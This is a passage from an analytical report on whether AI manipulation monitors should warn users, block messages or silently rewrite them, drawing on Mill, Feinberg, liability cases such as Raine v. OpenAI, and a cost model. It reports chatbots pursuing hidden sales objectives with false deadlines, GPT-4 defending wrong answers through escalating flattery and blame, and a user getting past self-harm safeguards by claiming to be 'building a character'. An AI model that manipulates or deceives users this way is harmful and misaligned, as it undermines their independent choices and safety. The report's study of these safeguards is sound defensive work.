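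Whether blocking respects autonomy more than warning does depends largely on what autonomy means. Susser and colleagues describe it as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Autonomous people can think through their options and act on their conclusions, and on reflection they would accept their reasons and values as their own. By this definition, a person with every option open can still lack autonomy if someone else has secretly shaped her reasons.

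### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real infringement of liberty in this, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is only a risk, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him and let him go. Mill makes an exception for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking.

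By this standard, a monitor should usually warn. The broker's customer has to click or type before anything happens, so there is time to warn her. The harm is also uncertain, since the managed fund might earn enough to justify its fee. There is less time when an AI agent can act within seconds of the user agreeing, for example by copying the user's home folder. If a warning can't reach the user before the agent acts, there is a good case for holding the transfer.

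Mill's exception for excitement is harder to apply. It plausibly covers the woman in Singapore who believed she was helping Elon Musk and whom doctors later diagnosed with psychosis. A false deadline also causes some excitement, but if feeling slightly rushed were enough to justify a block, the exception would cover much of ordinary shopping.

Mill also discusses the sale of poisons. He accepts compulsory labels because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the substance is dangerous. He rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, which would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. The argument for labels supports telling customers that a chatbot has instructions to favour one fund. It is weaker for a monitor's notes because, unlike poison labels, they are often guesses, and a customer could reasonably wish not to receive a false accusation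 against an honest adviser.

### Soft paternalism and voluntary choice

Paternalism means interfering with people without their consent and for their own good. In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg (1971) opposed treating adults this way, partly because he thought people who are not allowed to choose lose the ability to judge for themselves. But he thought the state could prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or intervene briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. This view is now called soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* disputes that it is a faithful development of Mill, calling it a "very severe hedging" of his ban on paternalism.

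The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses the bridge to explain the difference between soft and hard paternalism. Suppose the traveller speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him until someone found out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to go ahead, the soft paternalist would let him cross, even if he intended to die. A hard paternalist might sometimes stop him anyway.

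Feinberg later argued that a choice should have to be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious, more likely or harder to reverse. Such choices therefore need closer checking. The table applies this standard to cases already described.

| Case | Reason to doubt that the choice is voluntary | What the person could lose | What soft paternalism supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper picks a sponsored e-book | The shopper may not notice the steering | The price of a book | A warning |
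| A user shares a home folder with a coding assistant | The user may not know that the task does not require it | Years of private documents | A hold until the user understands the request |
| A customer buys the managed fund, knowing the fee and the broker's interest | None | About £320 in the first year | No block |
| Charlie puts money into a fake trading app | He believes the profits are real | Most of his savings | A temporary block while someone shows him the evidence |

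Soft paternalism could justify almost any block if every mistake made a choice nonvoluntary. Feinberg tried to prevent this by distinguishing mistakes about facts from unusual values. A man who puts arsenic on his eggs because someone swapped the labels has not chosen to poison himself. But if a woman pays a higher fee because she likes having a person manage her money, she chooses it voluntarily, even though the choice may be unwise.

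Most factual mistakes call only for information, which a warning can provide. A block is easier to defend when the person hears the evidence and still holds the false belief, as the woman in Singapore did. In her case, the police could establish that the account did not belong to Musk. A monitor could not use the same argument to stop people from reading that tax cuts pay for themselves. Most academic economists reject that claim, but blocking it would require an official position on economic policy, which protecting someone from fraud does not.

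Feinberg feared that protected adults lose their judgement, but the experiments with AI monitors were too short to test this. If he is right, a monitor that removed every manipulative message would leave people unprepared for unmonitored conversations. But exposure to manipulation may not teach them much. In AI Watchdog, people who practised writing a manipulative message complied about as often as people who had only read the definitions.

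### Manipulation as a wrong to autonomy

The argument for blocking begins with how manipulation harms choice. According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation can lead people towards ends they have not chosen and make them act for reasons that are not their own. The broker's false deadline does both if the customer wants a cheap investment but buys an expensive one for fear of missing an offer. Removing the deadline would leave both funds available and let her compare them without the lie.

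On this view, the block restrains the broker and not the customer. We do not usually think that the police treat victims like children when they stop a fraudster. Mill also accepted interference with fraud, but he was less certain about open persuasion for profit. He thought that if people may do something, others must generally be free to advise them to do it, but he hesitated over advisers who make a living by encouraging what society considers harmful, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He suggested that perhaps nothing is lost if people choose "on their own prompting", away from those who profit from tempting them. But he also found it odd to punish the keeper while the gambler goes free, and wrote that he would "not venture to decide". A chatbot that hides its instructions is easier to condemn than a gambling house, because the gambling house's customers know what it is selling.

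Philosophers also disagree about how much manipulation damages autonomy. According to Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation normally leaves the target to make a choice, and that an autonomous person would not always reject it, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. Noggle replies that false beliefs can prevent people from achieving their chosen ends, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy.

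Both points have some merit, but they apply to different tactics. Some participants shown manipulative chatbot replies recognised the flattery and enjoyed it anyway, so blocking it would take away something they wanted. Few people would want a false deadline, because it works only if they believe it.

A blocking monitor must also judge which influence is manipulative, despite the problems of definition and measurement that Carroll and colleagues describe. At the end of his survey, Noggle warns that it would be unjust to use the idea of manipulation to dismiss choices we merely dislike or do not understand. He cites Sarah Skwire, who criticized the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for attributing purchases they considered irrational to manipulation. Skwire thought this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than the economists, though Noggle does not say whether she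 was right about them.

A monitor makes this mistake if it treats a surprising decision as evidence of manipulation. The warden came close to this when it falsely flagged the honest hiring consultant. A safer monitor would look for a specific wrong that someone else can check, such as an invented deadline or a false identity. Because the warden only warned, the user could still read the consultant's doubts about the preferred candidate and decide that the warden was mistaken. A blocking monitor would have hidden those doubts, and the user might never have learned that this candidate was weaker.

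### How advice steers people

An advisory monitor also influences people, even when every statement it makes is true. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word "nudge" for any way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing incentives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as nudges.

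This does not make warnings manipulative. Susser and colleagues do not regard nutrition labels as manipulation, because the labels encourage people to slow down and make better-informed decisions. But whoever writes a label decides what to put on it. A list of calories draws attention to health rather than taste, and a note about the broker's fees draws attention to cost rather than service. Framing also matters. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same operation is described as having a 10% death rate. A monitor could similarly describe the managed fund's extra fee as 1.6 percentage points or as £320 in the first year.

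Designers have to word a warning somehow, and any wording will influence users. But as Noggle points out, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse deliberate influence. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that would not justify pushing a rival for a job out of the door. A monitor's operator should therefore choose the wording that users understand best, even if a more alarming version would change more decisions.

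Recommendations steer people more strongly than facts do. Every note from the warden contained a recommendation, and participants generally trusted the warden. Over months, a user might start to follow such notes without reading the reasons. Noggle's survey lists making people doubt their own judgement, so that they rely on the manipulator's advice, as a manipulative tactic. A monitor that often tells users they are being fooled might have the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

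The definition of autonomy by Susser and colleagues suggests how to write better notes. "The fund's documents mention no deadline" gives the customer a reason she can check and adopt as her own, whereas she can follow "Do not buy this fund" only by trusting a second adviser. A bare warning of manipulation is also inadequate in their view, because people need to know who is trying to manipulate them, how and why. The note that best respects autonomy may therefore be long, which is a disadvantage if people are in a hurry.

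### Silent rewriting as covert influence

An open block and a silent rewrite can remove the same sentence, but only the block gives the user a chance to object. Susser and colleagues point out that coercion is normally open, so people can object to it. They cannot object to an influence they do not notice. A customer who sees the notice "message withheld" knows that someone has limited what she can read. If the monitor silently edits the message, she believes she is reading the broker's words.

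The edit gives her a false belief about the broker, even if it exploits no bias and makes her beliefs about the fund more accurate. She might conclude that the company is honest and later phone one of its salespeople, with no monitor to protect her. Rewriting also hides evidence that she could have used to protect herself. If she had seen the false deadline with a warning beside it, she might have left.

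Susser and colleagues argue that even benevolent manipulation harms people, because the harm lies in how they come to decide as well as in the result. They imagine a man who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has disappeared. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. The ChatGPT users who complained about being switched between models without notice had a similar reason for concern, even if the second model gave better answers.

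Covert influence may sometimes be justified. Susser and colleagues accept that saving a life could outweigh the harm if there were no other way. Noggle's survey considers a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, but helping her without manipulation would still be better. A monitor can nearly always avoid covert influence by marking the edit and offering the original. Silent rewriting is therefore very hard to defend, even when the replacement text is accurate.

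### Blocking a message and blocking an action

A monitor that blocks a message limits what a person can learn, including whether the block was justified. When a bank holds a payment, by contrast, the customer knows exactly what it has stopped, and she can still read, ask questions and argue that the bank is wrong.

Mill, in an earlier chapter of *On Liberty*, objects to letting rulers decide for people "what doctrines or what arguments they shall be allowed to hear". He is writing about government censorship. A company that filters its own chatbot has much less power than a state, and its users can often go elsewhere. But his objection concerns the interests of listeners as well as speakers. Even if a chatbot has no obvious right to free speech, its users may want to hear an argument that the monitor classifies as manipulative. The message may contain useful facts in an objectionable form,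 and even a lie can be evidence about the company that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

There is also an argument that blocking can respect autonomy more than warning, because some influence works as soon as a person sees it. Study participants who knew that a confession was a deepfake often still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. A warning does not fully restore independent judgement in such cases. A cover that describes the problem and lets viewers choose whether to watch the video would give them a chance to avoid the influence altogether without losing access.

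Blocking restricts a person's freedom more directly than warning does, because it stops her from carrying out her decision. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that a short restriction may increase someone's autonomy in the long run. For example, a person who is blocked from sending her savings to a criminal will have more options next year than if she had sent them. This argument is stronger for a large, irreversible loss than for a purchase the customer can cancel.

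### Blocks that people choose in advance

A block is not paternalistic in the usual sense if the person has agreed to it. Feinberg discusses Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and promise to ignore any later order to release him. When he begs them to untie him, they keep their promise, because his calm instructions express his wishes better than his pleas under the Sirens' influence.

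An AI user could make similar arrangements. Someone who often stays up late with a companion app could ask a monitor to replace any message after midnight that pleads with them to keep talking. Someone worried about scams could ask it to hold large purchases for a day, or until a sister approves them. The person chooses the restriction while thinking clearly, so the monitor does not have to decide on its own what is good for them.

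It is harder to know what to do when people change their minds. Feinberg thought that if both decisions were fully voluntary, the earlier one should prevail, provided the person had given up the right to revoke it. But Mill argued that the law should not enforce an agreement to become a slave, because a person cannot use freedom to give up all future freedom. Blocking a few messages is far less serious and does not require a permanent commitment. A setting that takes a day to cancel would guard against a sudden impulse and still allow a lasting change of mind, though it would not stop a patient scammer.

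Consent must also be informed. A provider should not treat a sentence in its terms of service as permission to edit whatever users read. Users need to know what the monitor looks for and how it responds. A user who knows this could sensibly agree to let it clean up sales messages without a notice each time, much as people let an email filter remove spam. The objection to secrecy is then weaker, but it still applies because the user cannot tell which messages the monitor has changed. Keeping the originals in a folder would help by letting the user check.

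Some defenders of paternalism appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that people would agree to certain rules, such as compulsory seat belts, if they had suitable knowledge and motivation. Most people would probably agree to a monitor that stopped impostors from emptying their accounts. Whether they would agree to one that filtered political arguments is much less certain, so actual consent is the safer basis for that kind of filtering.

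### Visible blocks, appeals and short delays

Many chatbot users will not have chosen their monitor's settings. For them, a visible block is better than a hidden one because they can question it. A useful notice would include the kind of content withheld, the reason, and how to see it. If the user can open the message at once, the block is effectively a forceful warning. If another person has to approve the request, the user has less control but can still get a mistake corrected.

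Letting people challenge a block does not always prevent delays, as the Philadelphia hospital trial showed. An appeal also does little good if it goes to the people who imposed the block, as in Singapore. An independent reviewer would be a better safeguard, but would have to decide within hours if an offer closes the same night.

Soft paternalism directly supports short delays, but only when someone uses the time to find out whether the choice is voluntary. The British rule on payment holds comes close to meeting this condition, because a bank may hold a payment only if it needs the time to make enquiries. An hour's pause before every chatbot purchase would be harder to justify, because nobody would be checking whether the purchase was voluntary.

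A delay can also become a ban in effect. Mill argued of taxes meant to discourage drinking that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford it. Extra forms and waiting times have a similar effect. A retired investor might spend an afternoon getting a block lifted, while a nurse on a double shift might give up.

### Children and people in crisis

Mill's presumption in favour of warning applies to adults who can use their judgement. For children, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the burden of proof shifts to those who oppose protection. This supports stronger defaults on companion apps for children, including blocks they cannot remove, but it does not show that a 17-year-old needs the same restrictions as an eight-year-old. Feinberg thought that children also need to make some choices to become capable adults. Restrictions that loosen with age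 fit this concern better than a single ban that ends at 18, though they need more reliable age checks.

An adult in a crisis may need similar protection for a shorter time, but only if their judgement is impaired and they are in danger. Feinberg observed that a drunk or emotionally upset person should still be free to walk home across a safe bridge. By this test, a monitor could stop a chatbot from encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, but it should not interfere when a grieving user asks for a recipe. Blocking conversations on all the emotional topics that triggered ChatGPT's rerouting would be too broad. Control should also return to the user once the danger has passed.

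### The power of the monitor's operator

The operator of a popular monitor applies one definition of manipulation to a huge number of conversations, so a small bias could have large effects. A company that runs a monitor might flag a competitor's sales pitch and allow its own. A monitor might also flag one political party's emotional appeals as manipulative and allow similar appeals from the other. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens democracy because democratic institutions depend on people making independent decisions. A biased monitor would threaten democracy for the same reason.

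Advisory monitors can be biased too, but users can compare each note with the message it describes. With a visible block, they at least know that something is missing. Silent rewriting gives the operator the most power, and users are least likely to notice if that power is abused. The eight-week political experiment used silent edits to make covert persuasion hard to notice.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that AI assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that the principles for doing so should come from fair public deliberation. The same reasoning applies to a monitor, which can restrict what an assistant tells its user. Operators could publish their rules and record every block, so that outside auditors could test whether the monitor treats similar messages from different companies or parties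 alike. However, the auditors would need access to private conversations, which would reduce users' privacy.

Competition could also limit an operator's power if users who distrust the operator can switch to another monitor and keep the same chatbot. They cannot do this when the provider builds a compulsory monitor into its chatbot.

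## Who is responsible when a warning is ignored

With an advisory monitor, the user makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the company behind the chatbot can argue that the user knew the risk and accepted it. The strength of that argument depends on how useful the warning was and what else the company could have done.

### An ignored warning about a fund

Suppose the broker's managed fund also charges 5% to anyone who leaves within three years. The chatbot tells the customer that the offer closes tonight and does not mention the charge. An independent company's monitor sends her a private note saying that there is no deadline in the fund's documents and that leaving early would cost about £1,000. She reads it and buys the fund anyway. Four months later she needs the money and pays the charge.

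The customer bears some responsibility because she knew about the charge and could have waited a day. The broker is still responsible for the false deadline and the hidden objective, even though another company warned her. The monitor's operator did its job by catching the lie in time and giving her facts she could check.

If she sued the broker for negligence, a court could divide the loss. Under the principle of contributory fault, known in most of the United States as comparative fault, the court reduces the compensation by the injured person's share of the blame. If it put her share at 30%, the broker would pay

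(1 − 0.30) × £1,000 = £700.

English courts make no such reduction for deceit, which means a false statement by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. A person who suspected the lie may still have a claim. In *Zurich Insurance v Hayward* (2016), an insurer had settled a worker's injury claim although it suspected him of exaggerating. The UK Supreme Court let it undo the settlement once it could prove the lie. By the same reasoning, a customer who only half believed the deadline could still have a claim if it influenced her decision. But the broker might reply that it told the chatbot to favour the fund and never to invent a deadline. She would then struggle to prove deceit, and the court could again reduce her compensation for her own carelessness.

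### How the answer changes with the facts

If the note had only mentioned "possible manipulation", she could not have learned about the charge from it. A duty to warn generally requires a company that knows of a hidden danger to describe it clearly enough for people to avoid it. Ignoring a vague note is much less careless than ignoring a specific one, and the operator would have done its job badly.

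She is also less responsible if this was her fortieth alert of the day. If 38 of the previous 39 were false, it was reasonable to guess that this one was too, as a doctor might with yet another drug alert. The operator set the monitor's sensitivity and is therefore responsible for the false alarms that made the correct warning hard to recognise.

A 15-year-old should not have been able to buy the fund, so the broker would be responsible for the sale however clear the note was. Courts usually judge how careful a child was by comparison with other children of the same age. Minors can also cancel many contracts, which makes it harder for a company to rely on its terms of use.

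The operator bears more responsibility if its monitor could have held the purchase until morning. The operator had already checked the documents, so it had good grounds for a short delay. However, the power to block does not by itself create a legal duty to use it. English and American courts rarely require strangers to rescue someone, though they often expect people who take on a protective role to perform it with reasonable care. The customer would have a strong case if the operator had advertised that it stops dishonest sales, or if she had switched on a hold for large purchases herself. If the operator had promised only advice, she could reasonably have complained about a hold.

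### Why a warning may not excuse an unsafe design

American law once let companies rely more on warnings. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, allowed sellers to assume that buyers would read and heed a warning. But in 1998 the institute said that a warning is not enough if it leaves much of the danger in place and the company can reasonably remove that danger through a safer design.

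The Texas Supreme Court adopted this view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against this. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld his compensation because the jury had evidence of a safer design that competitors already used.

The preamble to the EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a similar principle, that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial losses such as the customer's £1,000.

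A false deadline helps no customer, so the broker should remove it rather than count on someone else's warning. But the broker cannot remove the risk that the managed fund will lose value unless it withdraws the fund, so a clear warning is the right response to that risk.

### Raine v. OpenAI

American courts now have to apply these principles to ChatGPT. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Insurance Journal, 2025).

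The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* states that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so this is the plaintiffs' version of events. In an amended complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI had chosen to remove a safeguard that automatically ended such conversations, which was in effect a blocking monitor.

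OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. According to TechSpot, the company also blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product. Its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. According to OpenAI's court filing, Adam got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character".

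OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT often gave the right advice. But if the parents are right about the flags, OpenAI also had many signs that the advice was not working, and repeating it was a weak safeguard. The misuse argument is also open to challenge, because misuse usually counts against a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI had foreseen this use well enough to prohibit it. The company may have a stronger argument on causation, because Adam was already at risk. A jury would have to decide whether a different response from ChatGPT would have changed the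 outcome.

### What courts have decided so far

The Raines' claims remain allegations. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the cases. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later put the number of coordinated cases at 19.

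Special rules for children would settle only some of the ChatGPT product liability cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion that led to the consolidation order. The motion described eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

The litigation is still growing. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and also say that users can easily get around some of the safeguards. These complaints make the company's promises part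 of the dispute. A parent who relied on a promise of safety had less reason to supervise a child's chats.

In a similar suit against Character.AI, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That ruling did not establish fault. In March 2026, courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts may encourage the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, but a social media feed is a different product from a chatbot.

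Another lawsuit is about warning people outside the conversation. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did so. California's Supreme Court recognised a duty to protect outsiders in that case. Courts may hesitate to extend the duty to chatbot companies, because a therapist knows each patient far better than such a company knows its users.

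### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

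The overseer in Article 14 is usually an employee, and another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The broker's customer has none of these, so it would be odd to expect more of her than of a trained overseer. A chatbot that sells funds would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

People may also fail to resist a bias they are aware of. In AI Watchdog, people often followed suggestions even when they had noticed the accompanying tricks. A monitor can also create automation bias if users take the absence of a warning as a sign that a message is safe.

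### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice for that situation.

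An advisory monitor could put users in a similar position. The broker writes the chatbot's instructions and the operator decides when to warn, while the customer sees only the messages and the notes. If the companies then attribute the loss to her click, she takes the blame for a system she did not design. The comparison is imperfect because the pilots could not leave the aircraft, whereas she could have closed the chat and kept her money. She has real control over the purchase, and therefore some responsibility for it, if the warning is clear and specific. A vague or constant warning gives her very little control but still leaves a record that someone warned her.

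### Professionals who challenged a chatbot

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study that casts doubt on whether people can protect themselves by questioning a chatbot. If they can, it may be fair to rely on their judgement. Researchers analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Many of the prompts asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

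The model typically defended its original recommendation, even when it was wrong. It first responded to doubts with more statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. In one reply, it blamed the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

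Defending an answer is not always manipulation, since a good colleague also offers more evidence when challenged. Walsh describes the model's tactics but does not report how many consultants gave up a sound objection, so we don't know how often the human check fails. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

Even so, these were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, and nobody had secretly instructed the model to sell a product. The broker's customer has less expertise and is using a chatbot with a hidden objective. A company should not treat her freedom to ask questions as a safeguard if its chatbot's answers are part of the problem. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the model's output. An independent monitor could criticise the output, but the customer would still need time to check the facts.

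### Whom users blame

Users often blame the company, but not always. Shi and colleagues asked 34 participants who was responsible for each manipulative reply. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot supplied dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Participants seem to have treated the false licence as a design decision and the references as a malfunction.

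Six people blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery, although flattery was one of the tactics participants recognised least often. People may therefore blame victims for falling for manipulation they might miss themselves. One participant said a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area", so a notice may reduce the blame a company receives even if it does not protect users.

The sample was small and mostly young, and participants judged prepared replies in which they had nothing at stake. None of the scenarios included a monitor, so the study does not show whether people would blame a user more after a correct warning. Shi and colleagues argue that human organisations should be accountable whatever users think, because a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the AI did it.

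### Wrongful and missed blocks

A user bears little or no blame for a wrongful block. If a monitor closes the broker's chat by mistake and the customer misses a real offer, she made no decision that a court could count against her. The operator is responsible for the error and for how quickly it is corrected. This changes if the customer knew about an override and could easily have used it.

American law gives makers of filtering software some protection from claims over blocking. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Kaspersky was not liable when its security software blocked programs from a company called Zango. A rival later accused Malwarebytes of blocking its programs to harm its business, and in 2019 the same court held that the protection does not cover blocking a competitor for that reason. Both cases were about blocking other companies' software, and a court might treat a provider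 that blocks its own chatbot differently.

Failures to block are central to the Raine case, and they can also endanger people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs. The order protected her while the case continued but did not settle the dispute over the earlier months.

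Liability also affects how operators set their monitors. If any warning excused operators, they would have a reason to warn about almost everything. If they paid for missed blocks but never for wrongful ones, they would block too much. Wrongful blocks probably lead to fewer lawsuits, because the harm is usually smaller and people may not know what they missed. The rules for British banks are more balanced. Banks must refund most scam victims even after a warning, but they need reasonable grounds to hold a payment.

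### What records to keep

None of these disputes can be settled fairly without good records, and the two designs need different ones.

| Monitor | What to record | What the records help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The chatbot's message, the exact note, how long it was on screen, the number of recent alerts and what the user did next | Whether the user had a fair chance to act on the warning |
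| Blocking | The original message or action, any replacement, the reason for the block, what the user saw, and the time and result of any appeal | Whether the block was justified and what the delay cost |
| Both | The monitor's version and settings, and human reviews of a random sample of exchanges in which it did nothing | How often it misses manipulation |

The random sample matters because a missed attempt produces no alert, so a log of alerts alone would make a poor monitor look reliable.

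Such records can contain very private conversations. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's chats to the court under seal, and his family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Operators could limit the risk by deleting most records after a fixed period and restricting access to the rest.

Companies may also prefer to keep no records, because a stored risk score that nobody acted on is useful evidence for a plaintiff. The EU's new directive gives them less reason to do this. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

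## Which threats suit warning and which suit blocking

Warnings and blocks both fail sometimes, and the failures do more harm in some conversations than in others. A wrongful block on a sales message may waste a few minutes, while an ignored warning about a scam can cost someone their savings. A simple model of these harms helps to compare the two designs, though it is an illustration devised for this report and not an established formula.

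### A cost model

| Symbol | Meaning | In the broker's chat |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of exchanges that are manipulative | How often a chatbot invents a deadline |
| *m* | Chance that manipulation sways a person who has no monitor | The customer buys the managed fund because of the deadline |
| *L* | Loss if it does | The extra fees |
| *s* | Detection rate | Share of invented deadlines that the monitor catches |
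| *f* | False-alarm rate | Share of honest exchanges that it flags |
| *h* | Heed rate | Share of correct notes that customers act on |
| *g* | Share of false warnings that people follow | Customers who reject sound advice after a mistaken note |
| *C* | Cost of following a false warning | Ending up with a worse fund |
| *B* | Cost of a wrongful block | Missing an offer that really does close tonight |

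A warning helps if the monitor detects the manipulation and the person heeds the warning. It does harm if the person follows a false one. A block helps whenever the monitor detects manipulation, but every false alarm has a cost. The average net benefit per exchange is therefore:

- Warning: p·m·L·s·h − (1 − p)·f·g·C
- Blocking: p·m·L·s − (1 − p)·f·B

Blocking wins when its net benefit is larger, which is when

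p·m·L·s·(1 − h) > (1 − p)·f·(B − g·C).

The left side is the loss people would suffer after ignoring correct warnings. The right side is how much more harm wrongful blocks do than false warnings. If everyone heeded correct warnings, the left side would be zero, and blocking would be better only if a wrongful block did less harm than a false warning. That is possible when the monitor replaces the blocked reply with something harmless. For example, mistakenly replacing a companion app's reply with a plain farewell does the user almost no harm.

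The comparison assumes that both designs share one detector, so *s* and *f* are the same for each. In practice, an operator could make a blocking monitor act only when it is more certain, which would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulation. The model also assumes that a correct block or a heeded warning prevents the whole loss, but a chatbot may try again. It treats the heed rate as fixed, but frequent false alarms would lower it. It also assigns no harm to correct blocks, although some people would rather see a manipulative message than have it hidden.

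The hardest number to estimate is *p*, partly because it depends on how manipulation is defined. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a test that found dark patterns in about half of conversations with 14 AI models. The test counts flattery and claims to have human feelings as dark patterns. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI is widely used for deliberate manipulation, or especially effective at it, outside experiments.

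### Example: the warden

In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden prevented 35.0 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a manipulative AI and cost 8.6 good decisions per 100 with an honest one. In the model's terms, m·s·h is 0.350 and f·g is 0.086. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, advice does more good than harm only when

p > 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%.

If giving in to manipulation costs ten times as much as following a false warning, the threshold falls to

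p > 8.6 / (350 + 8.6) ≈ 2.4%.

A warden that helps someone protect a folder of private documents could be worthwhile even if only one conversation in 40 were manipulative. The same warden would probably do more harm than good if it commented on every choice of restaurant. Both estimates are rough, because the researchers treated harm to honest conversations as an exploratory question and had only 120 participants.

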